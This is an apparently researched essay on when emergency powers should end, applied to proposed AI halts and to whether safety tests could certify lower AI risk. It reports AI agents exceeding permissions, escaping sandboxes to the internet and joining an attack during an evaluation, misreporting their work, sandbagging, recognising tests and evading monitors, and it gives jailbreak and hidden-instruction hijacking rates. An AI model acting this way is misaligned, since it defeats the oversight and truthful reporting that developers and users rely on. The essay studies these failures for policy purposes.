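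Lewis examined 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. His paper gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies designed to be temporary had about 3.7 times the risk of others, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of calling an agency temporary from the effect of giving it a job that is soon finished.

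Closing an agency also does not necessarily end its powers. Lewis counts an agency as closed if it lost its name, place and purpose, even when its staff and some of its functions moved elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created a new board to carry out the remaining work. France's emergency powers likewise outlasted the emergency. Anyone checking whether a mandate has ended has to track its powers, budget and staff as well as the agency's name.

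### Argument, interest and habit

A mandate can last for decades without anyone having to claim that it is preventing a hidden danger. The United States set up the Federal Helium Reserve in the 1920s to supply helium for airships, and the reserve survived into the 1990s, long after the airships had gone.

The argument also seems to have played little part in extending the Iran emergency. Neither Trump nor Biden claimed that decades of calm proved the measures were working. The identical notices suggest habit, and the reference to the 1981 agreements suggests that the government still finds the emergency legally useful. The renewal of the September 11 emergency is closer to the argument, but it does not cite the lack of attacks as evidence either. France suffered more attacks during its emergency, including the one in Nice in 2016, so its lawmakers did not need to explain a quiet period.

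Self-interest can lead officials to create emergencies as well as prolong them. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." A president who can act faster by declaring an emergency has a reason to find one. He may also sincerely believe in the danger, so it is hard to separate his motives by reading official statements.

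The New Deal bodies offer some evidence about what happens when a problem visibly fades. The eight created to relieve poverty and unemployment lasted about eight years on average, compared with 31 for the others. Boin and colleagues think that they closed because the extreme hardship of the 1930s had passed, and that sunset clauses had little to do with it. Their staff presumably wanted to keep their jobs, but they could not easily claim that mass unemployment was still there but hidden. The argument for continuing lets staff at a preventive body make that claim about the threat they work on, so self-interest may have more influence there.

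One way to tell whether someone defends a mandate out of belief or self-interest is to offer to move the protection to another agency. A defender worried only about the threat should accept if the other agency would do the job equally well, while one who mainly wants to protect a budget will probably resist.

Which remedy will work depends on why the mandate continues. Better evidence can persuade someone who honestly believes the threat remains. A sunset clause can end a power that continues only because nobody has reviewed it. When the people deciding on renewal benefit from the mandate, someone else has to decide. A search for hidden dangers would not have closed the helium reserve, because nobody was keeping it open out of fear.

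## Where the argument appears in AI policy

No international body yet holds emergency powers over advanced AI, so nobody has had to defend such powers after years of calm. But researchers have drafted agreements that would create them. Of two recent drafts, one would stay in force until the danger has passed, and the other has a deadline.

### A halt of unlimited duration

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work that could produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who are members of MIRI's technical governance team, think the halt might have to last for decades.

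The draft would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft would also outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence. As a last resort, countries could use military force against a data center being used to build superintelligence.

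Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to "persist until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous." They suggest that safe enough conditions may include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence. They may also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

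These are loose exit criteria. They do not specify how many years a record must cover or who must agree for there to be a consensus. They also appear in the explanation of the plan, whereas the draft's article on duration reads "The Agreement shall be of unlimited duration."

Ending the halt would take a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the restrictions in force on its own. A technical body could change details such as the training limits unless the council vetoed the change. A review conference would meet every three years to check whether the agreement was achieving its purposes, not whether it was still needed. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

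If a halt completely prevents anyone from building an AI system, that system can't cause a catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is then no evidence of whether the system would have been dangerous, however long the halt lasts. A delegate to the seventh review conference might still cite 21 years without a catastrophe as proof that the halt was working and had to stay.

The criterion about alignment research could cause a similar problem. Researchers would have to build their record on the weaker systems that the agreement allows. Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where people could not recover from a failure. A delegate who wanted to continue the agreement could therefore dismiss any record of success because the systems were too weak. He might be right, but he could make the same objection after 10 or 50 years of success.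 To avoid this, the parties would have to agree beforehand which results on weaker systems would be enough to begin the cautious project.

Scher and colleagues cite current evidence rather than treating the absence of a disaster as a reason to keep the mandate. For example, they point to AI models that cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and to surveys in which many experts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. This is the better form of the argument, because new evidence could weaken it. However, their draft does not require anyone to produce new evidence at each review.

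### An interim project with a deadline

The philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would create a body to build advanced AI rather than forbid it. He presents the draft as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and members would agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ calculations outside it without its approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the MIRI draft.

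MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly, at least for a while, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it. He also wants to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. He calls the treaty an interim arrangement because he would rather not lock in major decisions. The members would make definitive arrangements "not more than five years after the development of AGI or in 2045," whichever is sooner.

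MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, at any level of expertise. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AI had reached that point, but the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the committee recognized it at once, the deadline would be 2035. If the committee never recognized it, the deadline would be 2045. A reluctant committee could therefore delay the deadline by at most ten years in this case, whereas the MIRI draft has no such limit.

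The deadline forces a decision but does not end any powers. The members could adopt the interim arrangements as the definitive ones. The draft also has no rule for what happens if they fail to agree in time. If they treated the new arrangements as an amendment, these would need two-thirds of the votes, and the United States, with 52 percent, could block them alone. A true sunset clause would end the project's monopoly if the members missed the deadline. That would put pressure on whoever was blocking agreement, but the monopoly might end at a dangerous moment.

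The absence of a catastrophe would be more informative under MacAskill's treaty than under a halt, because the project would be building and running the systems people worry about. Five years of AGI without a catastrophe would be real evidence that those systems were safe under the project's controls, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the monopoly ended and a dozen companies could build their own.

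### Powers that outlast their reason

Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement, including centralized AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, could help an authoritarian government. But they think the current race is worse. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology. They suggest limiting abuse of the agreement through shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency.

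The earlier break-even formula included abuse of power only as a risk of continuing the halt. If ending the halt would also make a dictatorship more likely, the formula should count that risk as a reason to continue. It could justify continuing even after researchers had solved alignment. Scher and colleagues accept something like this when they say world leaders may also want to address unemployment, power concentration and geopolitical instability before lifting the restrictions.

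Each of those problems may be serious, but adding them to the exit criteria would let a mandate against extinction continue long after the risk of extinction had passed. Governments could deal with unemployment through ordinary laws. The comparison with one to ten people also fits the present better than the distant future. After a 20-year halt, the alternative might be a slow, jointly supervised project instead of a race between companies, and the parties would need to compare the risks again.

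The monitoring might also have to grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of three each year as algorithms have improved. At that rate, work that needs 16 chips today would need less than one chip in three years. To keep the same level of assurance, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable. They propose restricting research on algorithms mainly to avoid this. If some of that research continued despite the ban, the people enforcing the halt would have to choose between a weaker halt and more surveillance.

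In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the risks of superintelligence, lists ways in which a badly implemented pause in AI development could do more harm than good. One is that a government might build a strong apparatus to enforce the pause and drift toward totalitarianism. Another is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban," perhaps because officials keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

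Bostrom explains how a permanent ban could happen even if nobody wants one. A man who has decided to go swimming may balk at the cold water each time he reaches the edge. Officials who plan to allow superintelligence could likewise think "not today" each time the date arrived. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, so Bostrom is more concerned about a single dominant power or "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing." The Executive Council in the MIRI draft would be such a body.

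Bostrom also lists the opposite mistake. If nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop believing those who warned of danger. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. The second case would resemble the preparedness paradox if the early pause had in fact prevented harm.

Bostrom's view of the harm a long pause would do also depends on whose interests he counts. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its arrival, so launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. He deliberately leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them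 may accept a very long delay to lower the risk of extinction slightly, as Bostrom noted in earlier work.

Bostrom calls these ways for a pause to backfire "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely they are. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Regulation that allowed AGI once it met safety standards might be better than a ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could specify sensible exit criteria of this kind precisely enough.

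### Whether predictions of catastrophe can be tested

A halt is hard to end if no evidence could change the minds of the people who want it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that this is true of Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Scher and colleagues cite Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in their opening lines. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin their essay with critics' accusation that their work threatens the world. They therefore have a stake in the dispute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

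Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange goals, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues reply that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable." Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly conversation is "just not very much evidence" about a system's goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everybody.

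Yudkowsky has used the witch trials to explain why opposite observations cannot both support the same hypothesis. He and Soares cite bad behavior by AI models in support of their theory, including one model that tried blackmail and another that cheated on programming tasks. By Yudkowsky's own rule, good behavior by AI models must then count against the theory.

A month without serious misbehavior can count only slightly against the view that a model has dangerous goals. In an invented example, a model has a 95% chance of passing such a month if it has dangerous goals and a 99% chance if it does not. A good month then multiplies the odds of dangerous goals by about 0.96, while a bad one multiplies them by 5. This is consistent with the phrase "not very much evidence". Earl Warren, by contrast, treated the absence of sabotage as a sign that it was coming.

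Barnett and colleagues would dispute the factor of 5. They say that the bad behaviors on the list are all recognizably human, and so support a theory of humanlike goals better than one of alien goals. One reader of a forum copy of their essay answered that this does not make the systems safe, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. If that is right, evidence about whether an AI seems human is of little use in judging how dangerous it would be.

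Another reader objected to the demand for empirical evidence because some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems, and people dismiss experiments that produce a milder version as artificial. As the reader concluded, a logical argument can give good reason to worry before the behavior appears, but it is only as reliable as its premises. Whether training produces hidden goals is a factual question, and a long argument that depends on several such premises should leave people less confident than a short one.

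Optimists face the same difficulty. Someone who expects AI to stay friendly at every level of ability may predict exactly the same behavior as someone who expects it to turn on people once it can win, until it reaches that point. If so, years of friendly chatbots are not evidence for one view over the other. The charge of unfalsifiability is fairer against a pessimist who says that every observation fits his theory than against one who admits that his prediction differs from the optimist's only once AI can win.

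The claim in the book's title is falsifiable, because someone could build superintelligence and everyone could survive. But that test might kill everyone, and the halt would forbid it. The lack of a safe test is a reason to distrust anyone who is almost certain about the claim in either direction, though it does not make the claim false.

The two sides also disagree about whether earlier systems can provide useful evidence. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI can resist control in some situations but cannot take over the world, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but does not rule the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that period, as they did with earlier language models. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a solution tested on weak systems still has to work the first time on one strong enough to kill everyone. Failures in intermediate systems can inform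 a criterion for ending a halt only if they resemble the failures of later systems. Otherwise, the halt would have to continue or end on theory alone.

### The incidents of 2026

AI is not now in a quiet period. The feared catastrophe has not occurred, but no emergency mandate is in place that could be credited with preventing it, and AI systems have visibly broken out of their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized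 activity by its agents.

Such incidents, like the voting changes that preclearance blocked, are better evidence than a period of calm. They show that AI agents sometimes exceed their limits without being told to. They are much weaker evidence that AI will try to kill or overthrow people. METR thought the main motive for the Hugging Face attack was to understand how the evaluation was scored, and OpenAI said it had contained the September incident. An agent that breaks rules to do well on a test might also break them to pursue a larger goal, but none of these agents showed that it could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

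Anyone who wants controls on AI today can therefore cite the events of 2026 and does not need the prevention paradox. That could change if controls succeeded, because after ten years without incidents those events would be old evidence.

### Eleven days without training

OpenAI had to make a small version of this decision in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after the research model reached the internet. The Associated Press reported that month that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI restarted on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, and announced the restart on October 23.

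OpenAI therefore set the condition for restarting and decided when it had met it. It did not name a required test result in advance. "Confident" describes the company's state of mind, so an outsider could not have checked whether the condition was met on October 1.

The company did publish some evidence afterwards. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said that before resuming training, it had fixed the weaknesses, tightened network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down.

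This is far better than restarting because 11 days had passed without incident. A lack of escapes during the pause would have shown little, since the models were not training. Finding real weaknesses also shows that the test can detect some. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it missed, and fixing the flaws it found does not establish that a second test would find none.

OpenAI also reported only that it had not found "a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There could still be a route that is hard to exploit, or one that is easy to exploit but visible to the monitors. Relying on monitors may be reasonable if they work and someone can react in time.

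METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a relevant weakness in a separate pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one flaw in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. They published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

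The pause was not an emergency mandate, and OpenAI's incentives were the opposite of an emergency agency's. A government agency may lose its budget and staff when it declares a danger over, so it is tempted to keep its powers too long. An AI company loses time against its competitors for as long as it says the danger continues, which tempts it to restart too soon. In both cases, the decision would have been more credible if an outside examiner had checked the evidence first.

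OpenAI kept internet access blocked when it resumed training, so it did not return to the conditions of early September. It ended the more disruptive measure, the pause in training, and kept a less disruptive one, as the World Health Organization did when it ended the COVID-19 emergency and continued to monitor the virus.

### A task force with no end date

The American government has also created an AI body without saying when its work will end. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that President Trump chose Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," which will deal with AI companies, consumer and religious groups, and operators of critical infrastructure. Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

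His announcement set no timeline and did not explain what authority or oversight duties the group would have, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that the Force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role of the federal government. Counted from the announcement, the deadline would be the beginning of February 2027. The Force could continue after delivering the report.

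Nothing published so far gives the Force exceptional powers, so it is not yet an emergency mandate. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, though Clayton has said the Force will consider what Congress could do. The Force's stated goals are to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans, and no event would complete either. If Congress later gives the Force exceptional powers, it could set a closing date at the start, as the Senate did for its Y2K committee, or at least require evidence of a current danger each time it renews them.

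## Whether tests could certify that AI risk has fallen

Suppose Congress, or the parties to a treaty, gave a body exceptional powers over advanced AI and required evidence of current danger at each renewal. Companies and governments already test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Eventually a model would pass every test, and somebody would propose ending one of the powers, much as governments stopped vaccinating once WHO had certified the end of smallpox.

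### What a certificate would have to claim

WHO certified the absence of one disease. A certificate that "AI is safe" would be too broad for any test to support. Certifiers would have to specify a threat, the emergency power that could end, the most capable systems covered, and how long the certificate would apply. They might certify, for example, that over the next twelve months, models that can complete no more than half of a particular set of week-long tasks have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of spreading beyond their developers' control, even if developers no longer need a permit to train them.

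The words about the permit matter most because, without them, the certification would cover the risk under the mandate, which could be low only because the permit office turns away dangerous projects. AI companies have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that safeguards that block harmful actions limit what the company can learn about how its models would act without them. For example, if a filter stops an agent from reaching the internet, the agent's clean record is no reason to remove the filter.

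Testers can partly solve this by switching safeguards off in a closed environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the company's pre-release tests, includes results for the model working as an agent without the extra safeguards that protect customers. It refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison, which a test of the finished product might have missed.

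Testing a model with its company's filters switched off doesn't show what would happen if a government's emergency powers ended. Developers might train larger models or spend less on safety if permits were no longer required, and no laboratory test of an existing model can measure that.

Ending an emergency power would free careless developers as well as careful ones. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports figures from Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI, on how often models exploited flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A certificate based on OpenAI's result would not show what Google's model might do, so certifiers would have to test the worst system that ending the power would allow.

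### Searching for dangerous capabilities

The most reassuring result would be that a model cannot do what the threat requires. A model that is unable to break into a computer network will not do so, whatever its goals. A model's failure on a test of this ability would count toward ending an emergency power if testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance, and if any model able to carry out the threat would have passed. A pass would count against ending the power, though less strongly if the test is easier than carrying out the threat.

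Such a test has to be hard enough for the best models to fail it, and testers are running short of hard tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The *February 2026 progress report* (METR, 2026) notes that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. A month later Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best models could solve almost all of the benchmark. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because that interval includes 40 hours, nobody could have used the estimate to certify that the model was unable to do a 40-hour week's work.

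Harder tests are expensive because people have to do the tasks too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is a lot for a university but very little for a government deciding whether to keep a body that costs billions. The delay would be a bigger problem for a government than the cost, because models keep improving while people build the tests.

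METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The models still failed some of the new tasks. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So testers can still find things the best models cannot do, at least in work that requires judgment.

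Tests can also exaggerate a model's abilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that AI does much worse in real work. His evidence includes OpenAI's figures on its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026. On METR's benchmark, a model from early that year had managed about half of the 12-hour tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, so both figures can be right, but Naam's warning against using benchmark horizons to predict real work is fair. OpenAI's figure was also rising fast, having doubled from 23% in March. A test that exaggerates ability would prolong a mandate unnecessarily, which would do harm, though less than missing a catastrophe.

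The units used to measure AI ability can also mislead. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A certificate for models "up to ten times the present horizon" would therefore allow a much bigger real improvement at some starting points than at others.

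For any test, someone has to decide beforehand which result would matter. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about Anthropic's biology tests of its Mythos 5.2 model. Graders estimated that the work people had done with the model's help would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its upper biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know how many days would have reached it. The model would have crossed a threshold of 10 days but not one of 20. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that disputes over whether AI has crossed such a threshold can block action, and that there is no reliable way to confirm a crossing.

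A model could also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it checked for this by having another AI review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in the results. This was useful additional evidence, but the checklist depends on the developer being honest, and the review works only if the model's written reasoning reveals sandbagging. The second condition is getting harder to rely on. OpenAI's own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

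### Models that recognize a test

Many AI systems can already do harm, so testers also need to know whether they would. Testers usually put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does. Good behavior supports ending an emergency power only if the model would behave the same way in real use, which is doubtful if it can detect that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify transcripts of both. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three big companies scored higher than that company's older models.

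Li and colleagues measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. But they also cite Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of some runs. The true rate could be higher, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Recognizing a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. To check this at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026)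 puts the gap at 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

Models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly, which seems to explain the results. Those that correctly inferred it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, and so may have treated the warning as a trick, succeeded only 22.8% of the time. In a further experiment, telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot.

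This test made the models look more dangerous than they were. That is better than the opposite error, but evaluators can't count on it. Models that guessed the test's purpose correctly did better than the overall average of 46.1%, so if later models guess better, the same test could make them look safer than they are.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 shows an early sign of this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an artificial task on which the model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. That mention hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

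Anthropic has reported how often awareness of a test affects its models' choices, but not in which direction. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found signs of this effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The audit overstates the danger if awareness made the model behave worse, and understates it if awareness made the model behave better. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify what kind of awareness they measured.

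Gray Swan's 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore hard to interpret. The model may almost never game a test, or it may have recognized the scenarios as tests. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in this model than in its predecessor. For the result to be useful for a certificate, the testers would have to run the same scenarios with and without the clues that they are tests, and publish the difference. A small difference would make a good result much more convincing.

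### Five clean tests with a shared blind spot

If a model can recognize one test, it can probably recognize others like it. The usual formula for repeated searches would then give far too much weight to a series of good results, because it assumes that each search misses independently.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a test has a sensitivity of 60% when it works properly. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that a dangerous model would see through every test of this kind and behave well in all of them. The chance that it passes one test is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. The chance that it passes five is:

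0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ = 0.208

A safe model always passes in this example, so after five clean tests the probability that the model is dangerous is 0.208 / 1.208, or about 17%. Without the shared blind spot, it would be about 1%.

Further tests of the same kind hardly help. As the number of clean tests grows, the term 0.8 × 0.4ⁿ shrinks toward zero but the 0.2 remains, so the probability never falls below 0.2 / 1.2, or 16.7%. A thousand clean tests would lower the probability only slightly more than five would.

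Now suppose testers use a different kind of test each time, each with its own independent 20% chance of a blind spot.

| Clean tests | No blind spot | Same kind of test, shared blind spot | Different kinds, separate blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 34.2% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 24.7% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 20.1% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 17.2% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 16.7% | 0.1% |

Three different tests are better evidence than one test repeated any number of times. If officials would end a power once the probability fell below 10%, as in the earlier break-even example, four different tests would be enough, but repeating one kind of test never would be.

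Tests count as different only if they would fail for different reasons. Ten benchmarks by ten teams can all miss the same problem if a model recognizes every one as a benchmark. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations to make its tests more realistic, but it warns that small inconsistencies in the simulated parts can still reveal that they are tests. A record of what models did in real use cannot fail for that reason, though it can fail because monitors overlooked something. OpenAI thinks that combining fixed tests, observation of real use and searches by AI auditors is stronger than relying on any one of them.

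The 20% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Testers could get a rough idea of it by training a model to have the dangerous behavior and checking whether their tests detect it. WHO did something similar when it checked whether its searchers had found children with old smallpox scars. If the tests miss the planted behavior, the blind spot is large, but detecting it is only partly reassuring, because planted behavior may be easier to detect than behavior that developed by accident.

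### Blocked attempts and near misses

Records of real use would support ending an emergency power if agents attempted the named harm less and less often per task while monitoring stayed equally good. Attempts that a safeguard stopped still count as attempts, and by this measure the incidents of 2026 are evidence against removing controls on agents now.

A near miss can be informative even without apparent harmful intent. OpenAI disclosed that an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. The incident is good evidence that an ordinary misunderstanding can lead an agent to disable alerts, though poor evidence that agents seek to escape control.

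Finding no attempts in a large number of tasks can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose monitors see no attempts in a million tasks. If they catch every attempt, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million. If they catch only one in ten, that limit rises to about 30 in a million. A company whose agents perform ten million tasks a day could then have up to about 300 attempts a day, and its monitors would miss about 270 of them.

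The record also depends on what people ask agents to do. OpenAI notes that its internal monitoring reflects the work of its own researchers and may not apply in other settings. An agent that has only written code has had few opportunities to misuse a bank account. Because the developer decides what to record and report, an outside examiner would need to see the raw records as well as the totals.

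### Testing the safeguards that would remain

Officials could end an emergency power while models were still dangerous if the remaining safeguards were good enough. To check, testers would try to break those safeguards, as undercover investigators do at airports. Officials would have more reason to end the power if skilled testers repeatedly failed, and less if there was a serious breach.

Companies already run such tests. Some look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted what the model would refuse. Results differ so much between developers that an official could not judge the worst model's safeguards by the best model's. Gray Swan tested whether attackers could hijack a model by hiding instructions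 in material it reads, and the chance of success ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model.

A test attack may fail only because the testers had less skill or time than a real attacker would have. The testers also need to know which safeguards depend on the mandate. If the emergency body pays for the monitoring that catches intruders, that monitoring could end when the mandate does. The test should therefore include only safeguards that someone else has agreed to maintain.

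### Relaxing controls by capability level

Officials could run a withdrawal test in stages, freeing the least capable systems from the mandate first so that the possible harm starts small. At each stage, they would check for a rise in attempts and incidents before moving to more capable systems. A rise would be a reason to stop or reimpose the mandate, and several stages without one would support freeing the next level.

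Anthropic sells the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos has the looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Mythos caused no more harm than Fable, that would be some evidence that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary, although the comparison would be fair only if similar people used both.

The company has also described one precaution as temporary. It gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests by mistake. The reason it gives for narrowing the margin later is fewer mistaken refusals, not lower risk. A regulator could turn this into an exit criterion by stating how few serious jailbreaks, in a set number of attempts, would allow the margin to shrink.

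Relaxing the mandate in stages can give false reassurance if systems at the next level are dangerous in a new way. OpenAI says evidence that justified confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the next." Smaller steps reduce this problem because each system is more like the one before it, but many small steps can still lead to a system very different from the first. Officials would need new tests at each step, including tests for abilities that earlier systems lacked.

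### A model that failed

Passing a safety test would mean very little if no model ever failed. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of results from its own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes misreported what it had done and exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar."

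GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because it was more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it was less likely than earlier models to give up before finishing a task, but also more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using outside services when that could be unsafe. An older model might have stayed within its limits partly because it tended to give up. This is a reason not to extend one model's certificate to a more persistent successor.

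OpenAI gave up a product launch by shelving the model, so the bad result is more believable than a good one would have been. The bad result shows that the tests have some sensitivity, but not how much.

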